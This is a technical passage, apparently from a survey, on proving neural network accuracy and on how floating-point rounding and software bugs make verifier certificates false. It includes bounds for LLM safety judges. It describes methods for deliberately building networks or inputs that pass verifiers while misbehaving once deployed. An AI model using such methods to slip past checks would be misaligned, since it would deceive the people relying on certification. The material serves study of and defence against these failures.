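In the competition benchmark on the two-dimensional quadrotor, the plant is a small ReLU network trained to approximate the equations of motion, so verifiers don't have to handle the sines and cosines in those equations. The 68 proofs are therefore about the approximation. They apply to the equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error over the whole region and shows that V decreases despite that error.

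## Proving how accurate a network is

A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for a set of similar inputs, but not that the answer is correct. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat", a verifier can still prove that it answers "cat" for every image in the ball around that photograph. Certified accuracy also requires the answer to be correct, but this can be checked only for test images that people have labelled. A verifier can't check whether the answer for a new photograph is correct, because the photograph has no label.

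Proofs about accuracy concern averages. Suppose inputs arrive at random from some fixed distribution, such as the photographs a particular camera takes. The network's true error e is the probability that it misclassifies the next input. Nobody knows the distribution, so nobody can calculate e, but a sample of labelled inputs is enough to prove an upper bound on e.

### A bound from a held-out test set

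The simplest bound uses n labelled inputs that played no part in training. If the network misclassifies a share ê of them, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For example, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. It misclassified 1.8% of 10,000 test images. For δ = 0.025, the margin to add to the test error is √(ln(1/δ)/20,000) ≈ √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or 1.36%. So the true error is at most 1.8% + 1.36% ≈ 3.2%, with 97.5% confidence.

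The confidence level refers to the choice of test images. With bad luck, the sample contains unusually few images that the network gets wrong, and the bound is false. A verifier's proof doesn't carry this risk. But calculating the bound requires only the network's answers, so the method works for networks of any size.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for accurate networks because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% error rate would produce. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the exact binomial distribution instead, which gives the tightest possible bound. For 180 errors in 10,000 images, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.1%. Randomised smoothing uses the same calculation to bound a class's share of the votes.

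### Why training images need a different bound

We can't put the training error into Hoeffding's formula, because training adjusted the weights to fit those same images. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, it misclassified 0.7% of the training images but 50.8% of the test images.

A milder version of the problem arises when people choose between networks by their test scores, as Kaulen and colleagues did with 300 settings per method. Giving each of the 300 bounds 1/300 of δ fixes this, because all the bounds then hold at once. In the example, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(300/δ) = 9.39, and the allowance added to the test error rises from 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

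The shares don't have to be equal. If each network h gets a share P(h), and the shares add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for every network h at the same time. Now ê(h) can be the training error, because the bound holds whichever network training picks. We only have to fix the shares before looking at the images. The bound is useful if training ends at a network with a small training error and a large share.

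Weights are real numbers, though, so we can't give a positive share of probability to each of infinitely many equally plausible networks. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds avoid this problem by limiting the average error over a distribution of similar networks.

### Training error plus distance from a prior

One form of the PAC-Bayes bound is

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(2(m − 1))).

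- m is the number of training examples, here 55,000.
- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over the network's weights that we fix before seeing the training examples.
- Q is a distribution over the weights that we may choose afterwards. It defines a randomised network, which draws new weights from Q every time it classifies an image.
- ê(Q) is the randomised network's average error on the training examples, and e(Q) is the probability that it misclassifies a new input.
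- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P are the same and grows as Q moves to weights that P considers unlikely.
- δ is the largest probability with which the bound may fail.

Dziugaite and Roy used Gaussian distributions for P and Q, and centred P on the random weights w0 from which training starts. If P and Q had the same standard deviation s for every weight, KL(Q‖P) would be ‖w − w0‖²/(2s²), where w is the centre of Q. A larger s reduces this penalty, but it also adds more noise to the weights, which raises the training error. The bound is therefore best when training has found a wide region of weights in which nearly every network has a low training error. Dziugaite and Roy first trained a network in the usual way, then searched for such a region by adjusting the centre and spread of Q with gradient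 descent.

For the smallest divergence they report, 5,144, the square root is about 0.217. Adding the training error of 2.8% gives a bound of about 24%. A sharper form of the theorem, which avoids the square root, lowers this to 16.1%. The table gives results for four of their randomised networks, with bounds that hold with probability 96.5%:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training error | KL(Q‖P) | Proved error | Test error |
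|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 ReLUs | 471,000 | 2.8% | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Three of 600 | 1.2 million | 2.7% | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2.4 million | 2.9% | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 11.2% | 201,131 | over 100% | 50.3% |

The proved error bounds are roughly five to six times the measured errors, so the test set is a better way to find out how accurate these networks are. The bounds also apply to the randomised network rather than the original one, much as a smoothing certificate applies to the vote.

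Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why a network with many more parameters than training examples works on new images. Older theory, which considers only the network's architecture, gives error bounds above 100% for MNIST once a fully connected first layer has 72 units, and such bounds are called vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of this kind. Their method still gives a vacuous bound for the network trained on random labels, as it should.

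### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

PAC-Bayes bounds are still weak on harder images if the prior uses no data. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved an error of at most 31.5% on MNIST with all ten digits. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%, their best bound was 73.8%, for a network with about 10,000 parameters. The bound for a network with about 316,000 parameters was almost as good, at 75.8%, but the bounds for networks with nine or more layers were vacuous.

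*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2020) obtained much tighter bounds, partly by learning the prior from data. This is valid if the prior is learned from one set of images and the bound is computed on another. But García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10, Q then hardly moves from the prior, so the method amounts to an ordinary split into training and test images.

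Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an ordinary, unmodified network by training a second, simpler network for which a good bound is available. Whenever the first network is wrong, either the second is wrong too or the two disagree, so the first network's error is at most the second's error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement takes new images but no labels. For a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, the method proved an error of at most 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes bound on the second network, and 17.4% with a bound of the held-out type. Applying the binomial bound directly to the ResNet-18's results on the 10,000 test images would give about 6.4%.

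The largest networks with non-vacuous bounds are language models, and those bounds rely on compression. If a network can be written in b bits, we can give it the share P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b. (Marking where the description ends takes a few more bits.) *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by recording how its training data differed from what it would have generated itself. This takes about one bit per parameter and gives the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. The bounds improve with scale because larger models are more compressible relative to their training data. These theorems bound how badly a model predicts the next piece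 of text, not how often its answers are right.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the classification error of judges, which are language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. The base model is fixed in advance, so only the change made by fine-tuning counts towards the description length. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, Lamb, Torr and Rudner shortened the description of a very small change from 576 bits to 80. By the formula above, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this would reduce the allowance from 14.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Across five base models, the tightness of the bounds depended more on the complexity of the change than on the size of the model.

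### The same-distribution assumption

Held-out and PAC-Bayes bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that future inputs come from the same distribution. Ten frames from one video are not independent. They count as ten examples in the formula but may carry little more information than one.

A change in the distribution can invalidate the bound even if the network stays the same. Suppose a digit classifier misreads 11% of digits written in pencil and 1% of those written in ink. If a tenth of the digits are in pencil, its error is 2%. If half are, the error is 6%, and a 3% bound correctly proved for the first mix no longer holds.

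Lamb and colleagues list what must stay fixed in their case: the weights of the model the judge monitors, that model's standing instructions, the way it generates text, and the mix of prompts it receives. Anyone who changes the distribution by altering one of these has to compute a new certificate.

The bounds also apply only to the average error, so a network with an error of 2% could still be wrong every time on some rare kind of input.

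### Proving accuracy by understanding the network

If the set of possible inputs is small, we can run the network on all of them and count the errors. This proves its exact accuracy, with no sample and no δ. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether knowing how a network works makes a shorter proof possible. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

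Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the theorems treat all of them as equally likely. Each transformer's attention layer takes a weighted average of its internal representations of the four numbers. The researchers found that a number's weight more than triples when the number goes up by 1, so the largest number dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output.

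Each of their proofs combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem, proved on paper, guarantees that the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy for any network of this design. Running the calculation on a particular network's weights then gives a lower bound for that network. They measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this run:

| Method | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
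|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method works because attention takes averages. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on sequences that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy that can be proved by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and lowers the provable accuracy by 25 points.

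As with interval bounds, much of that loss arises because different parts of the network have their worst cases on different inputs. The correction in the table reduces the loss by moving the average effect of a shared input from one part to the other before bounding each part.

Small errors that follow no known pattern are harder to bound. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the bounds from compact proofs will get much looser with depth, as interval bounds do on ordinary networks.

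### Compact proofs for ReLU layers

Those transformers had no ReLU layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a layer of 512 ReLUs in a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each ReLU contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. They used this to prove upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the layer's relative error, in time proportional to the number of parameters. The actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds apply only to the layer's output, so they don't establish how often the network is right.

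Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did prove accuracy, for feedforward networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 inputs. The proof goes as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
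2. Compute its margin on one input. By symmetry, the margin is the same on all the others.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. Of 100 trained networks, 45 got a bound of at least 95%, but about half got a bound near zero. Many of those turned out not to work the way the explanation assumed. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% for all 100.

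The calculation these proofs would shorten takes only two seconds, so for now they are more useful for testing explanations than for guaranteeing accuracy. A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a low bound is weaker evidence against it, because the proof's assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

Accuracy proofs are hard to extend to larger networks mainly because people have had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for single feedforward layers but vacuous for the whole model.

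Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to estimate typical errors instead of bounding the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes this approach to estimating the average output of wide feedforward networks with random weights. Extending the method to trained networks could give good estimates of their accuracy, but an estimate can be too high, so it would not replace a proved lower bound.

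## Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers rely on theorems about networks that compute with real numbers. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the network that runs is a slightly different function from the one in the theorem. If the proved margin is only a millionth, rounding may turn it negative, which would make the certificate false for the running network even though the theorem is still true.

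Double precision, the common 64-bit number format, keeps 53 binary digits. Every whole number up to 2⁵³ fits, but between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ only the even ones do. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies exactly halfway between two numbers that the computer can store, and the standard rule rounds it to 2⁵³. Therefore

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) gives 2⁵³ + 2.

So the order of additions matters, and a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds 1,000 products. Software libraries choose the order for speed. For example, a graphics card splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. The order can change with the hardware, the software version or the number of images processed at once. Many networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by about six parts in 100 million.

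This is usually harmless. The smallest margin of the pencil-and-paper network is 0.5, and rounding in single precision changes it by less than a millionth. But if the constant 2.5 were 2.0000001, the smallest margin would be 0.0000001, and a verifier could correctly prove it is positive. Single precision can't store 2.0000001 and rounds it to 2, so the running network has a margin of 0 at the input (1, 1).

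Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations, where it can push a lower bound above the true minimum. A verifier that computes with exact fractions avoids this problem, but not the problem of rounding in the network itself.

### False certificates from a complete verifier

Katz and colleagues knew in 2017 that Reluplex had this weakness, and they named true floating-point soundness as a goal for later work. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, then showed how to find false certificates systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, in three steps:

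1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the perturbation ball with the smallest margin, which is positive but tiny.
3. Change this image by random amounts of up to 0.0000002 per pixel without leaving the ball, and keep the changes that lower the margin in the running network, until it is negative.

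The third step can succeed because the output is mostly noise at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated irregularly, even though no ReLU switched on or off.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five different ways of computing convolutions in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest convolution algorithm, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, and plain matrix multiplication on a graphics card for eight. These numbers don't measure how often certificates are false in ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard deliberately made every image a borderline case.

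Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier and a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. This protection isn't reliable, since Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN when they could choose the network's weights. They reject the fix of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that this difference covers the rounding errors.

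### Sound for the ideal network or for the one that runs

Some verifiers round all their bounds outwards. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this isn't enough to guarantee practical soundness. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce.

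The sum from the beginning of this section shows the difference. If a verifier adds 1 + 1 first, it never rounds, and its interval contains only the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. The verifier is therefore theoretically sound, but a computer that adds from left to right gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had also added from left to right, rounding outwards each time, its interval would have run from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and included both results.

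Interval bounds are therefore practically sound if the network always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the same number format. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always produce them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Linear bounds don't help, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

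To test this, Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, two of them from the CROWN family, on networks designed to misbehave only in certain computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another had one or the other of these accuracies depending on whether it processed ten images at a time or one, even on the same graphics card with the same software.

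All eight verifiers missed the bad behaviour of at least two networks. For one of these two, the failure is theoretical so far, because none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the behaviour. The other was the network that depends on precision, which behaves badly whenever somebody verifies it in double precision and deploys it in single. An attacker built these networks, so the experiment is weak evidence about honestly trained ones.

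### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

Rounding can also invalidate counterexamples. At the 2025 verification competition, the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 in checking for violations.

The tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of them can cause another tool's proof to be counted as incorrect. The number of incorrect answers in the regular track rose from 62 to 495. One tool, SobolBox, produced 437 of these, but the total for the other tools still rose from 7 to 58. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule.

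Ladner and colleagues point out that with a tolerance, two verifiers can give contradictory answers and both be right. One may prove the original property while the other finds a counterexample to the slightly relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified set and kept a tolerance only for the output. They also fixed the software version and the machine they used to check counterexamples. This makes the scores reproducible, but a borderline counterexample may still fail the check on another machine or software version.

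Such cases seem to be rare. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated networks from the competition into C. Of 208 properties with known counterexamples, only two had no counterexample that worked in the C version.

Rounding can even stop a single activation function from being monotone. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A proof that a network is monotone, like those for the engine-life estimator, could fail in the same way.

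### Does a cautious certificate absorb the rounding?

Lipschitz certificates overestimate how fast a network's output can change. Murray tested whether this leaves enough room for rounding errors, using the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network.

The first search allowed any inputs that single precision can represent. It started from a test image, moved to the boundary between two classes, and looked there for a certified point whose certified radius contained a point the network classified differently. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of three networks, which classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing.

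The certificates are therefore unsound, but only at tiny radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard radius for the MNIST network is 0.3, at least 150,000 times as large. The radii depend on the number format, and went up to about 0.009 in half precision (16 bits) but were below 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision.

The second search used the standard radii. For each certified test image, Murray looked within the radius for another ordinary image, with 256 brightness levels, that the network classified differently. Murray found none for any of the three networks. This doesn't prove that none exist, but it is plausible because most images had margins far larger than the rounding errors.

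Murray then altered the weights so that the networks computed almost the same function in exact arithmetic but had rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search now found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The search refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10, and the true numbers of false certificates may be higher.

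The certifier can't detect this alteration, because it leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged and the margins nearly unchanged. Using a larger constant wouldn't help. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant.

### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the exact margin and m̂ the margin that the computer gets. Suppose the two differ by at most E₁ at the input x, and by at most E₂ anywhere in the ball of radius ε around x. Then for every x′ in the ball,

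m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂.

The first and last steps move between the running network and the exact one, and the middle step is the ordinary Lipschitz argument. The program certifies x if the final expression is positive for every competing class. In the pencil-and-paper network, where L = 2 and the margin at the origin is 2.5, allowances totaling 0.000001 would reduce the proved radius from 1.25 to 1.2499995.

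To find E₁ and E₂, the program bounds, layer by layer, how far the rounded values can drift from the exact ones. If the drift before a layer is at most D, the drift after it is at most αD + β. In single precision, α is only slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers the layer's own rounding errors and grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values. The program also checks that no value can become too large for the number format.

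This bound holds for every order of additions, so it avoids the problem that Szász and colleagues found. But it assumes that the computer follows the standard rounding rules at every step. TensorFlow, a popular software library, departs from them by replacing extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. Murray shows how to extend the theory to this case, but the theory does not yet cover optimised operations on specialised chips.

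Murray checked the main theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The program rejected all the false certificates from both searches and certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks.

The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of six honestly trained networks in single precision. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and measured quantities that the basic method replaces with worst-case bounds.

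| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | With allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

Only CIFAR-10 loses a lot. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the ordinary safety margin Lε grows with the radius, and a typical CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times as long as the radius. For the EMNIST network with 62 classes, the ratio is about 35. That network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses less than a point, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

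The method is also fast. Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds, compared with many hours using exact fractions, and certifying an input then took 6 to 14 milliseconds.

### Other ways to close the gap

With outward rounding, a verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so its own rounding errors can't produce a false proof about the network computed in exact arithmetic. PyRAT works this way. To cover the network as it runs on a computer, the verifier must also allow for the network's rounding errors.

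GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics cards, makes such an allowance for every multiplication, and the allowances build up quickly. Murray measured GPUPoly's certified accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network, in an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball used above. In double precision it was 41.26%, and the allowances did not lower it. In single precision it was 0.02%. Even a modified version that does its own calculations in double precision and undercounts the network's rounding reached only 3%.

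Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, assume that the network computes without rounding. Their proofs in the yearly competition are therefore about idealized networks.

**Software verifiers that model rounding.** Software verifiers, which look for faults in ordinary programs, can model the exact rounding rules. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC got the most right, 371, but also gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong. These tools are useful for checking a single layer, but they can't yet replace neural network verifiers.

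Solvers that compute with exact fractions have a different drawback. Jia and Rinard note that these solvers' results apply only to a network that also computes exactly, which the usual software libraries don't support.

**Quantised networks.** Whole numbers add up exactly in any order as long as all the sums fit the number format. If a network's weights are all multiples of one fixed step and its activations are all multiples of another, the exact result of each layer is a multiple of the two steps' product. If this product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, any machine can recover the exact result by rounding to the nearest multiple. Verifiers can then reason about the same function that the computer runs.

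Coarse quantisation makes bounding harder, though. The traffic-sign classifiers for which no verifier could prove any property are coarsely quantised. Jia and Rinard also point out that there is much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem on randomised smoothing assumes that each noisy copy is exactly the image plus Gaussian noise. On a computer, the rounded sum can retain traces of the original image, which a classifier could use. Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that smoothing can therefore certify a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at distance 0.8. They also proposed a version that is sound in floating-point arithmetic. For the classifiers they tested, it gave the same certificates as standard smoothing at about the same speed.

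Rounding in the certifier can also make the computed radius larger than the true one. Jin and colleagues showed this in 2024 work cited by Murray, and found adversarial examples in the gap between the two radii. Rounding the radius down at every step prevents the overestimate.

**Sound arithmetic in zero-knowledge certificates.** A company can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to show that its network is robust without revealing the weights. These proofs compute in finite fields, where whole numbers wrap around at a fixed limit and fractions lose more precision than in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Azkaban*, point out that earlier systems overlooked the resulting errors, so their certificates could be false even though the cryptography was correct. Azkaban builds interval arithmetic with safe rounding into the proof. It certifies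 fairness up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system, and it also certifies robustness.

### When the gap matters

For an honestly trained network in single or double precision, rounding is usually a minor concern. Murray's search at the standard radii found no false certificates, and the ones Jia and Rinard found needed specially prepared images. Rounding remains a risk in borderline cases, especially with complete verifiers, which can prove properties whose true margin is almost zero. One precaution is to use the verifier to prove that the margin exceeds a small threshold t instead of 0. This guarantees the property for the running network only if someone has proved that rounding changes the margin by less than t.

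Rounding matters much more when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. Suppose a company accepts any network that passes a verifier. A supplier can then choose weights that make the rounding errors large, as Murray did, so no threshold picked in advance is safe. The company needs a bound on the rounding errors of that specific network.

Many chips now run networks with 16 or even 8 bits to save time and energy, and such low precision is a problem even without an attacker. In half precision (16 bits), the largest radius at which Murray found a false certificate was only about 16 times smaller than one of the standard radii for CIFAR-10. Neither Murray's method nor GPUPoly could certify any input in that format, because their worst-case error bounds became too large.

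A certificate that accounts for rounding may also become invalid when the user changes the hardware, the software library or the number format. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state exactly which implementations their results cover.

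## Faulty verifiers and proofs that a second program can check

Large programs contain bugs, and neural network verifiers run to more than 20,000 lines of code, according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025). A bug that makes a verifier report a false property as proved is much worse than one that only makes it slow, because the false answer looks exactly like a correct one.

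### Wrong answers in the competition

The yearly competition provides the best public record of such errors. The table shows each tool's errors in 2025 under both rules that Kaulen and colleagues used for accepting counterexamples. These errors include "violated" answers that lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
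| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tools gave the same answers in both columns. But each extra counterexample that the tolerance allows can cause another tool's correct "proved" to be counted as an error. This can happen, for example, if the smallest margin in a ball is 0.0000004. All 433 additional errors are "proved" answers that the strict rule had accepted. The totals don't show how many of those properties are false.

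The 2026 rules removed this problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample that works only with a tolerance (now 0.0001) earns full points for the tool that found it, but it can't be used to discredit another tool's proof. The regular track still had 1,135 errors. Agate, an unfinished verifier by a single developer, made 955 of them, NeuralSAT made 94 and nnenum made 58. Five other tools made 28 in total, and the remaining five, including PyRAT, made none.

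Comparing the results of different verifiers can miss false proofs. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers (transformers that classify images), and no competitor found a counterexample. But the proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

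### Questions with known answers

One way around this is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino built the SAT ReLU benchmark for this from the 3-SAT formulas mentioned in connection with the collision-avoidance networks. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of the 50 formulas that have a solution has a bug.

This tests the proving part of a verifier only if the attack that most tools run first finds nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with counterexamples that attacks can't find:

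1. They picked random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and gave each one of two classes. In the perturbation balls around half of them, they chose a random point close to a corner, where every number has changed by at least 98% of ε.
2. They trained the network to give the wrong class at this point, but only by a margin of about 0.01, since a larger margin makes the point easier for attacks to find.
3. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks in all the balls. In each round they reused the altered inputs from the latest 300 rounds, because training only on the newest ones kept undoing earlier progress.
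4. Afterwards they ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded the balls in which these found a counterexample.

Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 survived. In two networks that the researchers examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly, although the balls had radii of 0.2 and 0.5. The inputs without a planted counterexample are there so that developers can't assume every property is false.

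Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested "proved" properties that have a hidden counterexample:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of an image with its mean. At worst, each of them gave false proofs for 10 of 20 such properties. Both use the library auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and it assumed that the step from one block to the next always equals the width of a block.
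- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 properties on three networks. One used the activation function tanh, and the other two were vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to the external solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

The developers of the auto_LiRPA library have fixed its bug. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would probably not have revealed it, because both tools use auto_LiRPA and so had the same bug.

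No verifier gave a false proof on the 16 networks that contain only convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLUs, which account for 137 of the planted counterexamples. This is reassuring, since these networks are the most common kind, but a verifier can also avoid false proofs by returning no verdict. On the networks with a single convolutional layer and ReLUs, the best tool proved only 47.5% of the properties without a planted counterexample.

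### Why "proved" comes without evidence

A benchmark can expose a bug in a verifier, but it can't establish whether a particular answer is right. When a verifier answers "violated", it also gives a counterexample that the user can check. When the answer is "proved", most verifiers supply nothing to check, and running the same program again would only repeat any mistake.

There is a mathematical reason for this difference. Every false property has short evidence, a counterexample. If every true property also had evidence that a program could check in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP, because verification is NP-complete. This would mean that every problem with short evidence for "yes" also has short evidence for "no", which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, the evidence for some true properties must be extremely long, though many properties of practical interest may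 still have manageably short evidence.

Such evidence is called a proof object. The verifier records the steps of its proof, and a second program checks the record. The second program doesn't have to search for anything, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Contradictions as lists of multipliers

The pencil-and-paper network, with its margin m = 2.5 − h1 − h2, shows what a proof object contains. In the branch where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2x1. A violation would need

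2x1 ≥ 2.5, while the input range requires x1 ≤ 1.

Doubling the second inequality gives 2x1 ≤ 2. Together with the first, this implies 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. To convince somebody else, we only have to give the multipliers, which are 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that this always works for linear inequalities. It states that a system Av ≤ b has no solution v exactly when there is a list of multipliers y, none of them negative, with

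yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

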